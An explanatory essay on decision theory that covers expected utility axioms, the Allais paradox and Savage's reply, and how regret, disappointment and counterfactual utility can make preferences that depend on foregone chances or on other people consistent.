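# Can an agent be consistent when its utility depends on people it cannot affect and on what it is told afterwards?

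## What it means for preferences to be consistent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that can deliberate and act, should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain. The theory places few limits on what an agent may want. It concerns how the agent's wants and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the orthodox view, which is that they fit together when the agent prefers the option with the greatest expected value.

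Some preferences are hard to reconcile with that rule. A person may mind ending up with nothing far more when a large prize was nearly certain than when it was unlikely. Someone else may be content with a modest win until she hears that the option she passed over would have paid five times as much. A third person's ranking of two ways to help her neighbours may depend on how well people live in a place she will never reach and cannot influence. How much these agents value what they get also depends on chances that came to nothing, later news, or the lives of strangers. Decision theorists use "consistent" in more than one sense, and whether such an agent can be consistent depends partly on which sense is meant.

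### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome is a description of everything that happens and matters to the agent. How much that description may include is itself in dispute, but sums of money will do to begin with. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome. If a lottery L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

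EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The agent does not need to have these numbers in mind. In a 1947 appendix to their book on game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and worked out when an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The common version today has four axioms, the fourth of which later writers made explicit, according to *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018). A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B that it strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B that it is indifferent between them. The lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is written pA + (1 − p)C.

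- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: the comparisons form an order without circles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: some gamble between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two options does not change which of them the agent prefers. For every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

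An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so u and a·u + b describe the same preferences whenever a is positive. If u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, an agent who is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 75% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise, has u($1 million) = 0.75.

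People have doubted every one of these axioms. One objection to completeness, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a rational agent may not need to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who thinks that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, although the same person would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. Independence is the axiom an agent breaks when it cares about what could have happened but didn't.

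### The urn

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version of his problem, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 89 are red, 10 are black and 1 is white. Someone draws a ball at random. The agent chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D.

| | 89 red | 10 black | 1 white |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
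| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

A red ball pays $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. For black and white balls, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. Many people nonetheless prefer A to B and D to C. A would make them rich for certain, and they do not think the chance of a larger fortune is worth even a 1% risk of leaving with nothing. Under C and D they will probably leave with nothing, and since ten winning balls seem hardly worse than eleven, they choose D for its larger prize. In the experiments that Mongin reviews, from 1968 to 1979, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated expected utility in problems of this type. In a 2010 post on his blog The Big Questions, the economist Steven Landsburg put the share among his students at about a third.

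No utility function fits both preferences. For A to beat B,

u(1m) > 0.89u(1m) + 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0),

and taking 0.89u(1m) from each side leaves

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

For D to beat C,

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0),

and taking 0.89u(0) from each side leaves

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m),

which is the first result reversed.

Ordinary caution about money cannot explain the pattern, even though a fifth million is worth less to most people than a first. With u($0) = 0 and u($5 million) = 1, an agent prefers A to B only if u($1 million) is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and prefers D to C only if it is below 10/11. The agent from the earlier example, at 0.75, takes B and D, while a much more cautious agent, at 0.95, takes A and C. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, makes the same point with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000, where again no utility function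 satisfies both inequalities.

The clash comes from independence. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing, which is what B and D offer if the ball drawn is not red. A is then an 11% chance of $1 million mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and B is an 11% chance of L mixed with the same 89%. Replacing that 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. By independence, the agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers $1 million to L, and it prefers C to D on exactly the same condition. The derivation also assumes that a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Most decision theorists blame independence, but, as Mongin notes, the experiments cannot show which of the two assumptions people reject.

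### Allais's rational man and Savage's second thoughts

Allais published the problem in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, after a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952. Mongin concludes from the conference proceedings that Allais was concerned with "the rational man", although later economists mostly took the problem as evidence about how people behave. By Mongin's account, nearly everyone at the conference, including defenders of expected utility, already accepted that the theory described real people poorly. Allais thought rationality under risk consisted of three things: having ordered preferences, using objective probabilities where they exist, and never taking a lottery when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing A and D violates none of these, and Allais held that very prudent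 people of acknowledged good sense would choose them.

One could conclude that a rational person may choose A and D, or, more strongly, that some rational people must. Allais seems to have been tempted by the stronger conclusion. Mongin finds that reasons drawn from the choices alone, such as the appeal of certainty, support only the weaker one. To reach the stronger one, Allais would need people who live by general rules they are prepared to defend, and whose rules require them to choose A and D.

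Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose axioms for expected utility were on the programme in Paris, was given the problem over lunch. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, report that he chose A and D, which contradicted his own theory. Savage's theory assigns outcomes to states of the world, such as the colour of a ball, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's uses only probabilities. His counterpart to independence, which he called P2, requires that when two options yield the same outcome in some states, the preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is. He defended it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would. Savage argued that the businessman should therefore buy without waiting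 for the result.

Savage later restated Allais's gambles using 100 numbered tickets, much as the table above does with balls. In each problem, his choice made no difference on 89 of the tickets, and on the other 11 the two problems were the same. He still felt drawn to D, but he switched to C and wrote, "I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks small. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

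Savage could also have restored consistency by keeping D and giving up A, because the axioms rule out the pair without determining which choice was the mistake. Not everyone responds to the argument as he did. In a 1974 experiment that Mongin describes, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave each subject a written argument against the choices he or she had just made, then asked the subject to choose again. Seventeen of the 29 ended up with Allais's pattern. In an earlier study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, subjects moved towards the axioms on reflection, but he interviewed them in person and may have unintentionally persuaded them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and argues that Savage's case for his axioms as norms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

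Savage's argument also faces a technical objection, because Allais specified only the probabilities and Savage added the tickets himself. Suppose that D* pays $5 million on ten of the red balls and nothing on any other ball. D* carries the same 10% chance as D, but if it replaces D, no set of balls can be removed to make the two problems identical. An agent could accept everything Savage says about the tickets, prefer A to B and C to D, and still prefer D* to C. It would then rank D* above C and C above D, although D* and D give the same prize with the same probability. It must either give up the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter, or treat D* and D as equally good and give up transitivity. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests recasting the dispute between Allais and Savage as one about that principle and transitivity.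 The original puzzle remains, however. When MacCrimmon presented a similar problem in Savage's manner, with an urn of 100 balls, about 40% of his subjects still made the paradoxical choices at first.

### Axioms, losses and plans

Savage said that he used his axioms to "police my own decisions for consistency", by which he meant that his preferences obeyed the axioms. Consistency in this sense is a formal property of a set of preferences at one moment. A and D together are inconsistent, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

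Safety from sure loss is a more practical standard of consistency than obeying axioms, and it is commonly used to explain the harm in breaking one. An agent fails this standard if someone could run it through a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it surely worse off. Whether this can happen depends on the agent's preferences, which trades are on offer, and how far ahead the agent looks.

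An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it preferred earlier, provided nothing unforeseen has happened. The standard illustration is Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them sing and go home to Ithaca. He foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay. His preferences before the song may satisfy all four axioms, and so may his preferences during it, but the two sets conflict. He has his crew tie him to the mast and gets home, but suffers a humiliation he would have avoided if he could keep to his plans.

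Writers often treat these standards as one. Yudkowsky argues that an agent who chooses A and D will fail to keep to its plans, and that this exposes it to a money pump that costs it two cents. Some of his readers answered that an agent who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first. If they are right, that agent violates independence and cannot carry out the plan it likes best, but it loses nothing. So an argument that choosing A and D leads to a sure loss needs a premise about what the agent expects itself to do later, and that premise is open to dispute.

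### Separability across states and across people

Savage could ignore the red balls because he assumed separability across states, meaning that the value of what happens in one state of the world does not depend on what would have happened in another. Someone who chooses A and D violates this assumption. For her, getting nothing on the white ball counts more heavily against B, where a red ball would have paid $1 million, than against D, where it would have paid nothing. Regret and disappointment are two possible explanations. Later news can matter in a similar way when the agent learns from it what another ball or another choice would have brought.

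Separability across people has the same form, with people in place of balls. It holds when the ranking of two options does not depend on the welfare of people whom neither option affects. Suppose an agent can either give Ann 10 units of welfare and Ben none, or give them 4 each, while Cara's welfare stays the same either way. The agent judges each outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person. If Cara has 8 units, the agent prefers the equal split, because the lowest figure is then 4 instead of 0. If Cara has none, the agent is indifferent, because the lowest figure is 0 either way. The ranking therefore depends on Cara's welfare, which violates separability. Average utilitarianism, the view that a world is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, also violates separability when a choice affects how many people there are.

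An agent can break either kind of separability and keep the other. Someone who cares only about her own money and chooses A and D breaks separability across states but not across people, because other people's welfare doesn't affect her ranking. The agent who looks to the worst-off person can let u be that person's welfare and rank lotteries by the expected value of u. It then satisfies all four axioms, including independence, because the axioms do not restrict what u may depend on within an outcome. An agent can therefore care about people it cannot affect and still maximize expected utility, provided that their welfare is part of the outcome. It can also care about chances that came to nothing, but only if those chances can be part of the outcome too.

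## Finding out why the chances change what a prize is worth

An agent who takes A and D in Allais's urn seems to value the same sum of money differently depending on how likely it was, but the choices don't show why. One agent may fear finding out that the other option would have won, another may hate losing after expecting to win, and a third may need to make arrangements before the draw. Anyone who wants to add the missing feature to the description of the outcome has to know which cause applies. The table lists five possible causes and a way to detect each.

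| Possible cause | What matters to the agent | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing value of money | The sum received | Divide both chances by the same number; the preference stays the same |
| Regret | What the rejected option would have paid | Settle both lotteries with one draw instead of two; the preference may change |
| Disappointment | What the chosen lottery led the agent to expect | Pay the prize without revealing that there was a lottery; the effect disappears |
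| Preparation | What the agent did while waiting | Hold the draw at once; the effect disappears |
| Plain dislike of risk | The spread of the chosen lottery | Remove the feelings and the wait; the preference remains |

### Money, preparation and dread

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a simpler problem related to Allais's. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so the diminishing value of money cannot explain the switch, just as it could not in Allais's urn. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses this problem as a test case.

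Preparation can make the chances matter to someone who has no feelings about them. Suppose a woman may get a posting abroad in June. It is worth 100 to her if she has learnt the language and 60 if she has not. Lessons have to begin in January, and taking them leaves her 10 worse off whether or not she goes. At a 10% chance she skips the lessons, and the posting, if it comes, is worth 60. At a 90% chance she takes them, and the posting is worth 90 after subtracting the 10. If it then falls through, she has lost 10. An observer who overlooked the lessons would conclude that she minds missing the posting more when it was likely, as a disappointed person would. Her behaviour fits expected utility once the outcomes include the lessons, and the effect would disappear if her employer announced the decision in January.

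The resemblance to disappointment extends beyond this example. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* derives a formula for small gambles whose owner must decide how much to consume before learning the result. The formula fits many of Kahneman and Tversky's observations and partly resembles the theory of disappointment described below, so choices made during a long wait are weak evidence about feelings.

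A wait can also be unpleasant in itself. *Risk as Feelings* distinguishes anticipatory emotions, such as the dread a person feels while a risk is unresolved, from anticipated emotions, such as the regret a person expects to feel later. When there is nothing to prepare, a longer wait should increase the total dread but barely change the expected regret.

### Regret

The decision theorist David Bell and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put regret into theories of choice in 1982. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) explores the possibility that expected utility only appears to fail because money alone does not fully describe an outcome. Regret is the loss of value when a person later learns that the rejected option would have paid more.

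Koch and colleagues give Bell's formula in this form, where x is what the agent receives and y is what the rejected option would have paid:

value = x + f(x − y), with f(r) = 1 − exp(−λr)

The positive number λ sets how steeply regret grows. If the agent did better than it would have done otherwise, r is positive and f adds a little for rejoicing, though never more than 1. If it did worse, r is negative and f subtracts an amount that grows exponentially. Koch and colleagues use the term "counterfactual utility" for a utility function like this, which depends on both what happened and what would have happened under other choices.

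With λ = 0.003, and with separate draws for the two lotteries, the formula yields the usual choices in both problems.

| Option | Average payoff | Value including regret |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −820 |

In the first problem, someone who gambles has a 20% chance of getting nothing when they could have had $3,000 for certain. Since f(−3,000) is about −8,102, that chance lowers the gamble's value by 1,620. In the second problem, someone who picks the $3,000 lottery has a 15% chance (0.2 × 0.75) of getting nothing while the other lottery pays $4,000. Since f(−4,000) is about −162,754, that possibility alone lowers the value of the $3,000 lottery by 24,413.

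These magnitudes are hard to believe. Both lotteries in the second problem are free, yet this agent would pay not to be offered them. The agent prefers the certain $3,000 once λ reaches about 0.0023, but even at that value, missing $4,000 feels as bad as losing more than $10,000.

Much of the excess comes from counting money at face value. Suppose instead that $4,000 is worth 100 units and $3,000 is worth 80. Without regret, the agent would then be indifferent in both problems, so even mild regret is enough to decide the choice. If regret compares these units, the gamble in the first problem carries a 20% chance of missing 80 units, and the sure $3,000 carries an 80% chance of missing 20. The average miss is 16 either way, and an agent who minds one large miss more than several small ones takes the sure $3,000. In the second problem, the $3,000 lottery carries a 15% chance of missing 100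 units and a 5% chance of missing 20, while the $4,000 lottery carries a 20% chance of missing 80. The average is again 16, but now the $3,000 lottery has the largest miss, so the agent takes the $4,000 lottery.

All of this depends on settling the two lotteries by separate draws. Suppose instead that one ball drawn from 100 settles both lotteries in the second problem, and 20 of the 25 balls that pay $3,000 under one option pay $4,000 under the other. The agent now compares $4,000 with $3,000 on 20 balls, nothing with $3,000 on five, and nothing with nothing on the rest. The first two comparisons are those of the first problem, each a quarter as likely. An agent who chose the certain $3,000 in the first problem must now choose the $3,000 lottery.

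The same holds for Allais's urn, where the red balls cause no regret and the other balls give the same comparisons in both problems. Regret alone can therefore lead someone to choose A and C, or B and D, but never A and D. Someone who chooses A and D when they can see that a single ball determines the outcome of both options must have another motive, perhaps in addition to regret.

Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* also considers cases in which the agent never learns what the rejected option would have paid. These cases suggest a second test, since an agent who fears only finding out should stop paying to avoid it when the result will stay hidden. The economist Paul Anand objected that the sacrifice a person makes to avoid regret may be harder to measure than Bell suggested, because regret may be confounded with disappointment. Bell addressed this objection in *Reply—Putting a Premium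 on Regret*. Changing the number of draws helps separate the two. It alters what the rejected option would have paid when the chosen one loses, but not the chances within the chosen lottery, which are all that disappointment depends on.

### Disappointment

Winning $10,000 may make a person much happier when it is the top prize in a lottery than when it is the lowest. Bell used this example in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985), and Loomes and Sugden published a similar theory in 1986. Disappointment arises when an option turns out worse than expected, even if the agent rejected no alternative or never chose the option.

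Suppose an agent will win either $100 or nothing, and its expectation is the average payoff. The agent adds 0.2 for elation for every dollar the result exceeds the expectation, and subtracts 0.5 for disappointment for every dollar it falls short.

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 10 | 90 |
| Value of winning | 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 118 | 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 102 |
| Value of losing | −0.5 × 10 = −5 | −0.5 × 90 = −45 |
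| Value of the lottery | 0.1 × 118 + 0.9 × (−5) = 7.3 | 0.9 × 102 + 0.1 × (−45) = 87.3 |

At any chance p, the lottery is worth 100p − 30p(1 − p). The 30 is the difference between the two weights, 0.3, times the prize. The deduction vanishes when the result is certain, so raising the chance from 90% to 100% adds 12.7 to the lottery's value, while raising it from 0% to 10% adds only 7.3. If the weights were equal, there would be no deduction. The agent would still enjoy a surprising win more than an expected one, but it would make the same choices as an agent unaffected by surprise.

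Disappointment can produce Allais's choices even when one ball decides the outcome of every gamble. Suppose $5 million is worth 1 and $1 million is worth 0.9, just below the 10/11 at which an agent without such feelings would begin to prefer A to B. With the same weights, A is worth 0.900 and B 0.898, while C is worth 0.0726 and D 0.0730, so the agent chooses A and D. In Kahneman and Tversky's problems, raising the disappointment weight to 0.6 is enough to produce the usual choices even if utility equals the dollar amount. The 80% gamble is then worth 2,944, less than the certain 3,000, and in the second problem the $4,000 lottery is worth 544 and the $3,000 lottery 525. The feelings required are much less extreme than those needed under Bell's regret formula.

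But the weights can differ only so much. If disappointment counts for 1.5 and elation for 0.2, a 10% chance of $100 is worth −1.7, and the agent turns down a free ticket to avoid possible disappointment. That breaks even Allais's undemanding rule against passing up a better chance of a prize.

Researchers also disagree about what the agent compares its result with. Megiddo (2011), in *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, describes a lottery with a 1% chance of paying $1,000 and a 1% chance of paying $2,000. Someone who wins the $1,000 is delighted to have won at all but may be sorry not to have got the $2,000. If the chance of $2,000 had been only 0.1%, the winner would not feel that sorrow. The average payoff is $30 in the first case and $12 in the second, so a theory that compares the $1,000 with the average treats the two wins almost alike. *Disappointment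 without prior expectation* lets the agent compare its result with any of the prizes it failed to get, instead of with the average.

That broader theory includes some models that don't involve feelings, such as those in which the agent simply dislikes variance, a measure of how widely the payoffs spread. In the $100 example, the variance of the payoff is 10,000p(1 − p), so the deduction for disappointment is exactly 0.003 times the variance. An agent who felt nothing but disliked variance to that degree would value every lottery on this prize exactly as the agent who feels disappointment does. Larger prizes could distinguish the two agents, because doubling the prize doubles the deduction for disappointment and quadruples the one for variance. But an agent can dislike risk in ways other than disliking variance, so choices alone may never show whether disappointment is the cause, which is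 a good reason to ask people how they feel.

### What people report feeling

Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997), in *Decision Affect Theory*, did this with 67 undergraduates at Berkeley. On each trial, a subject saw a gamble drawn as a pie chart, watched a pointer spin and stop, and rated the result from 50 (extremely elated) to −50 (extremely disappointed). Each gamble offered a chance, between 9% and 94%, of gaining between $5.40 and $56.70, and otherwise paid nothing. A matching set used losses. Each gamble came up twice so that every subject rated both results.

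A win of $56.70 averaged 46 when its chance was 9% and 36 when its chance was 94%. A loss of the same size averaged −45 when unlikely and −35 when likely. An unexpected win of $5.40 even pleased people more than an expected win of $9.70, and most individual subjects showed patterns of this kind. People who got nothing felt worse if they had been expecting a large win than if the win had been unlikely.

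A second experiment, with 47 subjects, included gambles in which neither result was zero. At even chances, subjects rated a win of $8 at 26 on average when the alternative was losing $32, and at 0 when the alternative was winning $32. They rated a loss of $8 at 3 on average when the alternative was losing $32, so some losses felt slightly better than some wins.

The formula that Mellers and colleagues fitted to the ratings has the same shape as the $100 example. For a gamble with results a and b, the feeling about a is, apart from a conversion to the rating scale,

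u(a) + (1 − s)·g(u(a) − u(b)),

where s is the subjective probability of a, and g turns the gap between the two results into elation or disappointment. Setting g to 0.2 times a positive gap and 0.5 times a negative one, and s to the actual chance, gives back the figures 118, 102, −5 and −45. The fitted formula left less than 1% of the variation in the average ratings unexplained, although it used 20 adjustable numbers in each experiment, to fit 100 averages in the first and 156 in the second.

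Subjects believed that the computer was adding up their wins and losses, but they knew they would earn no more than $8 in the first experiment, and the experimenters in fact paid everyone $6. A "win" of $56.70 was one entry in a long running total. The ratings are good evidence that surprise changes how a result feels, but because the real stakes were small, they are weaker evidence about how much surprise would matter if a year's salary depended on the result. The subjects had not chosen the gambles they rated, so the ratings are evidence about disappointment but not regret.

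It is less clear whether such feelings guide choices. Subjects in the second experiment also chose between pairs of gambles, and their choices had a correlation of 0.89 with a rule of picking the gamble with the better average predicted feeling. But subjective expected utility predicted nearly the same choices, and the correlation fell to 0.26 when its contribution was removed. As in the $100 example, the two predictions would have been identical if elation and disappointment had equal weights. The fitted weights were 29 for elation and 41 for disappointment, so the feelings added modestly to what expected utility predicted.

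Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov, in *Emotion-based choice*, later built a theory in which people choose the option with the greater expected pleasure. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, again used judged feelings to explain why people differ in their choices between sure things and gambles. They proposed a new theory rather than repeating the 1997 experiments, since they assumed that people measure a gamble against the less risky option.

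### When the value of a prize depends on the value of the lottery

In the $100 example, the agent's expectation was the average payoff, which is $90 at a 90% chance of winning. But the agent values that lottery at 87.3. If it knows this, perhaps it should measure its disappointment against 87.3 instead of 90. That would change the value of winning and of losing, and so the value of the lottery, which would change the expectation again.

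The circle has a stable point. Let V be the value of the lottery when the agent measures elation and disappointment against V itself:

V = 0.9 × [100 + 0.2(100 − V)] + 0.1 × [−0.5V] = 108 − 0.23V

The solution is V = 108/1.23, or about 87.8. Someone who starts from 90 and keeps recalculating gets 87.3, 87.92, 87.78 and so on, approaching the same number. Mathematicians call such a V a fixed point because putting it into the calculation returns it unchanged. The economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion also measures disappointment against the lottery's own worth.

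Megiddo, a mathematician at IBM, proposes this as a general way to build surprise into utility. In one version, a prize of m dollars with chance p, in a lottery whose cash value is u, feels like v(m, u, p) dollars. A prize above u feels like more than m, and one below u feels like less. Either effect is stronger when the prize was less likely, and raising u makes every prize feel smaller. If U is the agent's utility for sure sums of money, the lottery's value must satisfy

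U(u) = p₁U(v(m₁, u, p₁)) + … + pₙU(v(mₙ, u, pₙ)).

As u rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, because each prize is less impressive when it comes from a better lottery. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one value of u, so the circularity does not make the lottery's worth ambiguous.

The equation does not determine whether the agent likes or dislikes risk. That depends on v, for which Megiddo offers one formula as a possibility:

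v(m, u, p) = m × [1 + α(m − u) / ((1 + p) × max(m, u))]

With α = 0.5 and money at face value, a fair coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth about $152.24, more than its $150 average, because elation outweighs disappointment. The formula also multiplies the whole adjustment by m, so an agent who wins nothing feels no disappointment, however high its hopes were. The formula would have to change to describe the losing tickets in the $100 example.

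### Real chances and believed chances

The chance an agent really had of winning a prize may differ from the chance it believed it had, though so far we have treated them as one number. Mellers and colleagues had to separate them to fit their subjects' ratings. The subjects saw the actual chances on the screen, but in the fitted formula for the first experiment a 9% chance acted like 32% and a 94% chance like 64%. In a game against another player, there may be no agreed chance. Megiddo notes that the probabilities may then be the player's beliefs about what the opponent will do. If the player's preferences depend on those beliefs, he adds, no utility function can be fixed in advance without an assumption about how preferences and beliefs are related.

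Suppose a clerk forgets to put a woman's ticket into the drum. She believes she has a 90% chance of $100, but her real chance is zero. When she doesn't win, her disappointment is still the full −45, because it depends on what she expected. If she cares about belief in this way, her utility is belief-dependent, meaning that it depends on what she believes as well as on what is true. Someone else might care about the real chance, and object to having held a worthless ticket even if nobody ever discovered the mistake. The two people's choices look alike as long as belief matches the real chance, so telling them apart requires changing either the belief or the chance while holding the other fixed.

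An agent with belief-dependent utility can also gain by being wrong. In a later version of his argument, a 2011 chapter also called *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell remarks that people who are especially averse to disappointment may learn to be pessimistic about the future. In the $100 example, someone who believes a 90% chance of winning is only 10% gets 118 from a win and −5 from a loss. At the real 90% chance, they get 105.7 on average, against 87.3 for someone who believes the truth. But before the draw the pessimist values the ticket at only 7.3, so they would sell it for $10.

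## Deciding what counts as part of an outcome

Someone who chooses A and D in Allais's urn can reply that the table of prizes leaves something out. If the white ball comes up, she gets nothing with either B or D, but only with B has she turned down a certain $1 million. The table shows both results as $0. Redescription means adding the missing feature to the outcome, so that equal sums of money can count as different outcomes.

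Let N stand for "nothing" and N* for "nothing, after passing up a sure million". Her preference for A over B then requires

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(N*),

and her preference for D over C requires

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(N) > 0.11u(1m).

These no longer contradict each other, because u(N*) can be lower than u(N). With u(N) = 0, u(5m) = 1 and u(1m) = 0.9, she prefers D to C because D's expected utility is 0.100 and C's is 0.099, and she prefers A to B if u(N*) is below −0.1.

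The description of N* has to include the fact that the million was certain. The white ball pays $1 million under C as well as under A, so "nothing, when the other option would have paid a million" describes both of her losses and would not remove the contradiction.

### Broome's limit

The argument for redescription is that an amount of money is only shorthand for a fuller outcome. Most people would rather have $100 they earned than $100 they stole, and nobody calls them inconsistent. Similarly, if a person would spend years thinking about the million she turned down, a description of the outcome that gives only her bank balance is incomplete.

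*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) mentions two philosophers who argued for including more in an outcome. Paul Weirich proposed in 1986 that the risk an option carries is one of its consequences. John Broome proposed in 1991 that if regret or fairness matters to an agent, it belongs in the description of the outcome. But he counted two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to care which occurs.

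Under this rule, a gambler who minds losing on a white ball more than losing on a red one, simply because of the colour, cannot count the two losses as different outcomes. Regret is a harder case. Savage came to think that his own attraction to A and D was an error, and he might have said the same about minding N* more than N. But an unreasonable feeling can still hurt, so someone with a groundless fear of spiders has a good reason to sleep in a room without them. If N* includes misery, the rule seems to allow the distinction between N and N* even when the misery is foolish. If N* includes only the fact that a million was once available, the answer depends on whether that fact deserves any weight, which the axioms cannot settle.

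### Utility that looks at every option

Koch and colleagues turn redescription into a general method. In their version, an outcome consists of the option the agent chose, d, together with what every option would have paid, y₀, y₁ and so on. (They also allow for facts about the person affected, such as a patient's age, which the examples here leave out.) A counterfactual utility function ũ assigns a number to each combination. With two options, the value of choosing d is

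V(d) = the sum of P(y₀, y₁) × ũ(d; y₀, y₁) over all pairs (y₀, y₁).

Bell's regret formula is one such function. Ordinary utility functions are a special case, in which ũ depends only on d and what d itself yields.

Lotteries then become probability distributions over these fuller outcomes. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences between such lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some ũ represents them. As before, ũ is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The proof is short because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require outcomes to be sums of money.

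If outcomes are only amounts of money, Kahneman and Tversky's second problem mixes the same 75% chance of nothing into both lotteries of the first, so independence requires the agent's preferences in the two problems to match. A fuller description also records which lottery the agent took and what the rejected one would have paid. "Nothing, having taken the $4,000 lottery" is then a different outcome from "nothing, having taken the $3,000 lottery". The two options no longer share a third lottery, so preferences that don't match no longer violate independence.

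To get back to ordinary utility, Koch and colleagues add a fifth axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two situations if the agent is certain to choose the same option in both and that option has the same chance of each payoff, whatever the other options would have paid. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if an ordinary utility function represents them. A regretful agent can satisfy the first four but breaks the fifth, because it minds holding a losing ticket less when the ticket it didn't choose also lost.

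A weaker version of the fifth axiom lets the agent care about what the other options would have paid, but not about which payoffs occur together. The utility function is then a sum of terms, one for each option's payoff. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) shows that with only two options, such a function always leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility function. For instance, if regret and rejoicing were strictly proportional to the gap between payoffs, Bell's formula would be such a sum, and regret would never change a choice between two lotteries.

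Suppose a judge must release or detain someone awaiting trial, and counts it against detention if the person would have committed no crime if released. Counting this in favour of release instead would lead to the same decisions. Now suppose the judge has a third option, supervised release, and also counts it against detention if supervision would have been enough to prevent a crime. Counting this in favour of supervision instead would make supervision look better than plain release too, which the judge never intended. Koch and Imai show that with three options, no ordinary utility function can in general reproduce such a judge's decisions.

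### Two revolvers

Koch and colleagues' theorem answers an objection to counterfactual utilities that Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) raised in *Russian roulette*. Some statisticians want to express the medical rule "first, do no harm" by giving more weight to a patient whom a new treatment kills than to one whom it saves. In Gelman and Mikhaeil's version, switching treatments has a utility of 0.5 if it saves a patient who would have died under the old treatment, −1 if it kills a patient who would have survived, and 0 if it makes no difference. They apply this to someone who must play Russian roulette but may exchange a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 for one that kills with probability 1/7. If the revolvers' results are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations of chambers.

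| Old revolver | New revolver | Combinations | Utility of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 30 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1 | 0 |
| Dies | Survives | 6 | 0.5 |
| Survives | Dies | 5 | −1 |

The expected utility of switching is (6 × 0.5 − 5 × 1)/42, or −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous revolver. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this makes no sense, and they seem to be right.

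They propose to keep the extra weight on harm but apply it to chances instead of results. Survival depends on the spin of the cylinder and on nothing about the player, so they treat each revolver as giving the player a certain chance of survival. Switching revolvers raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7. The gain is 1/42, and half of that is 1/84, which is positive. They contrast this with two antidotes to a snakebite. The old one fails for the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the seventh with a different condition. The chances are the same as with the revolvers, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. A doctor who thinks this matters can still use the original rule.

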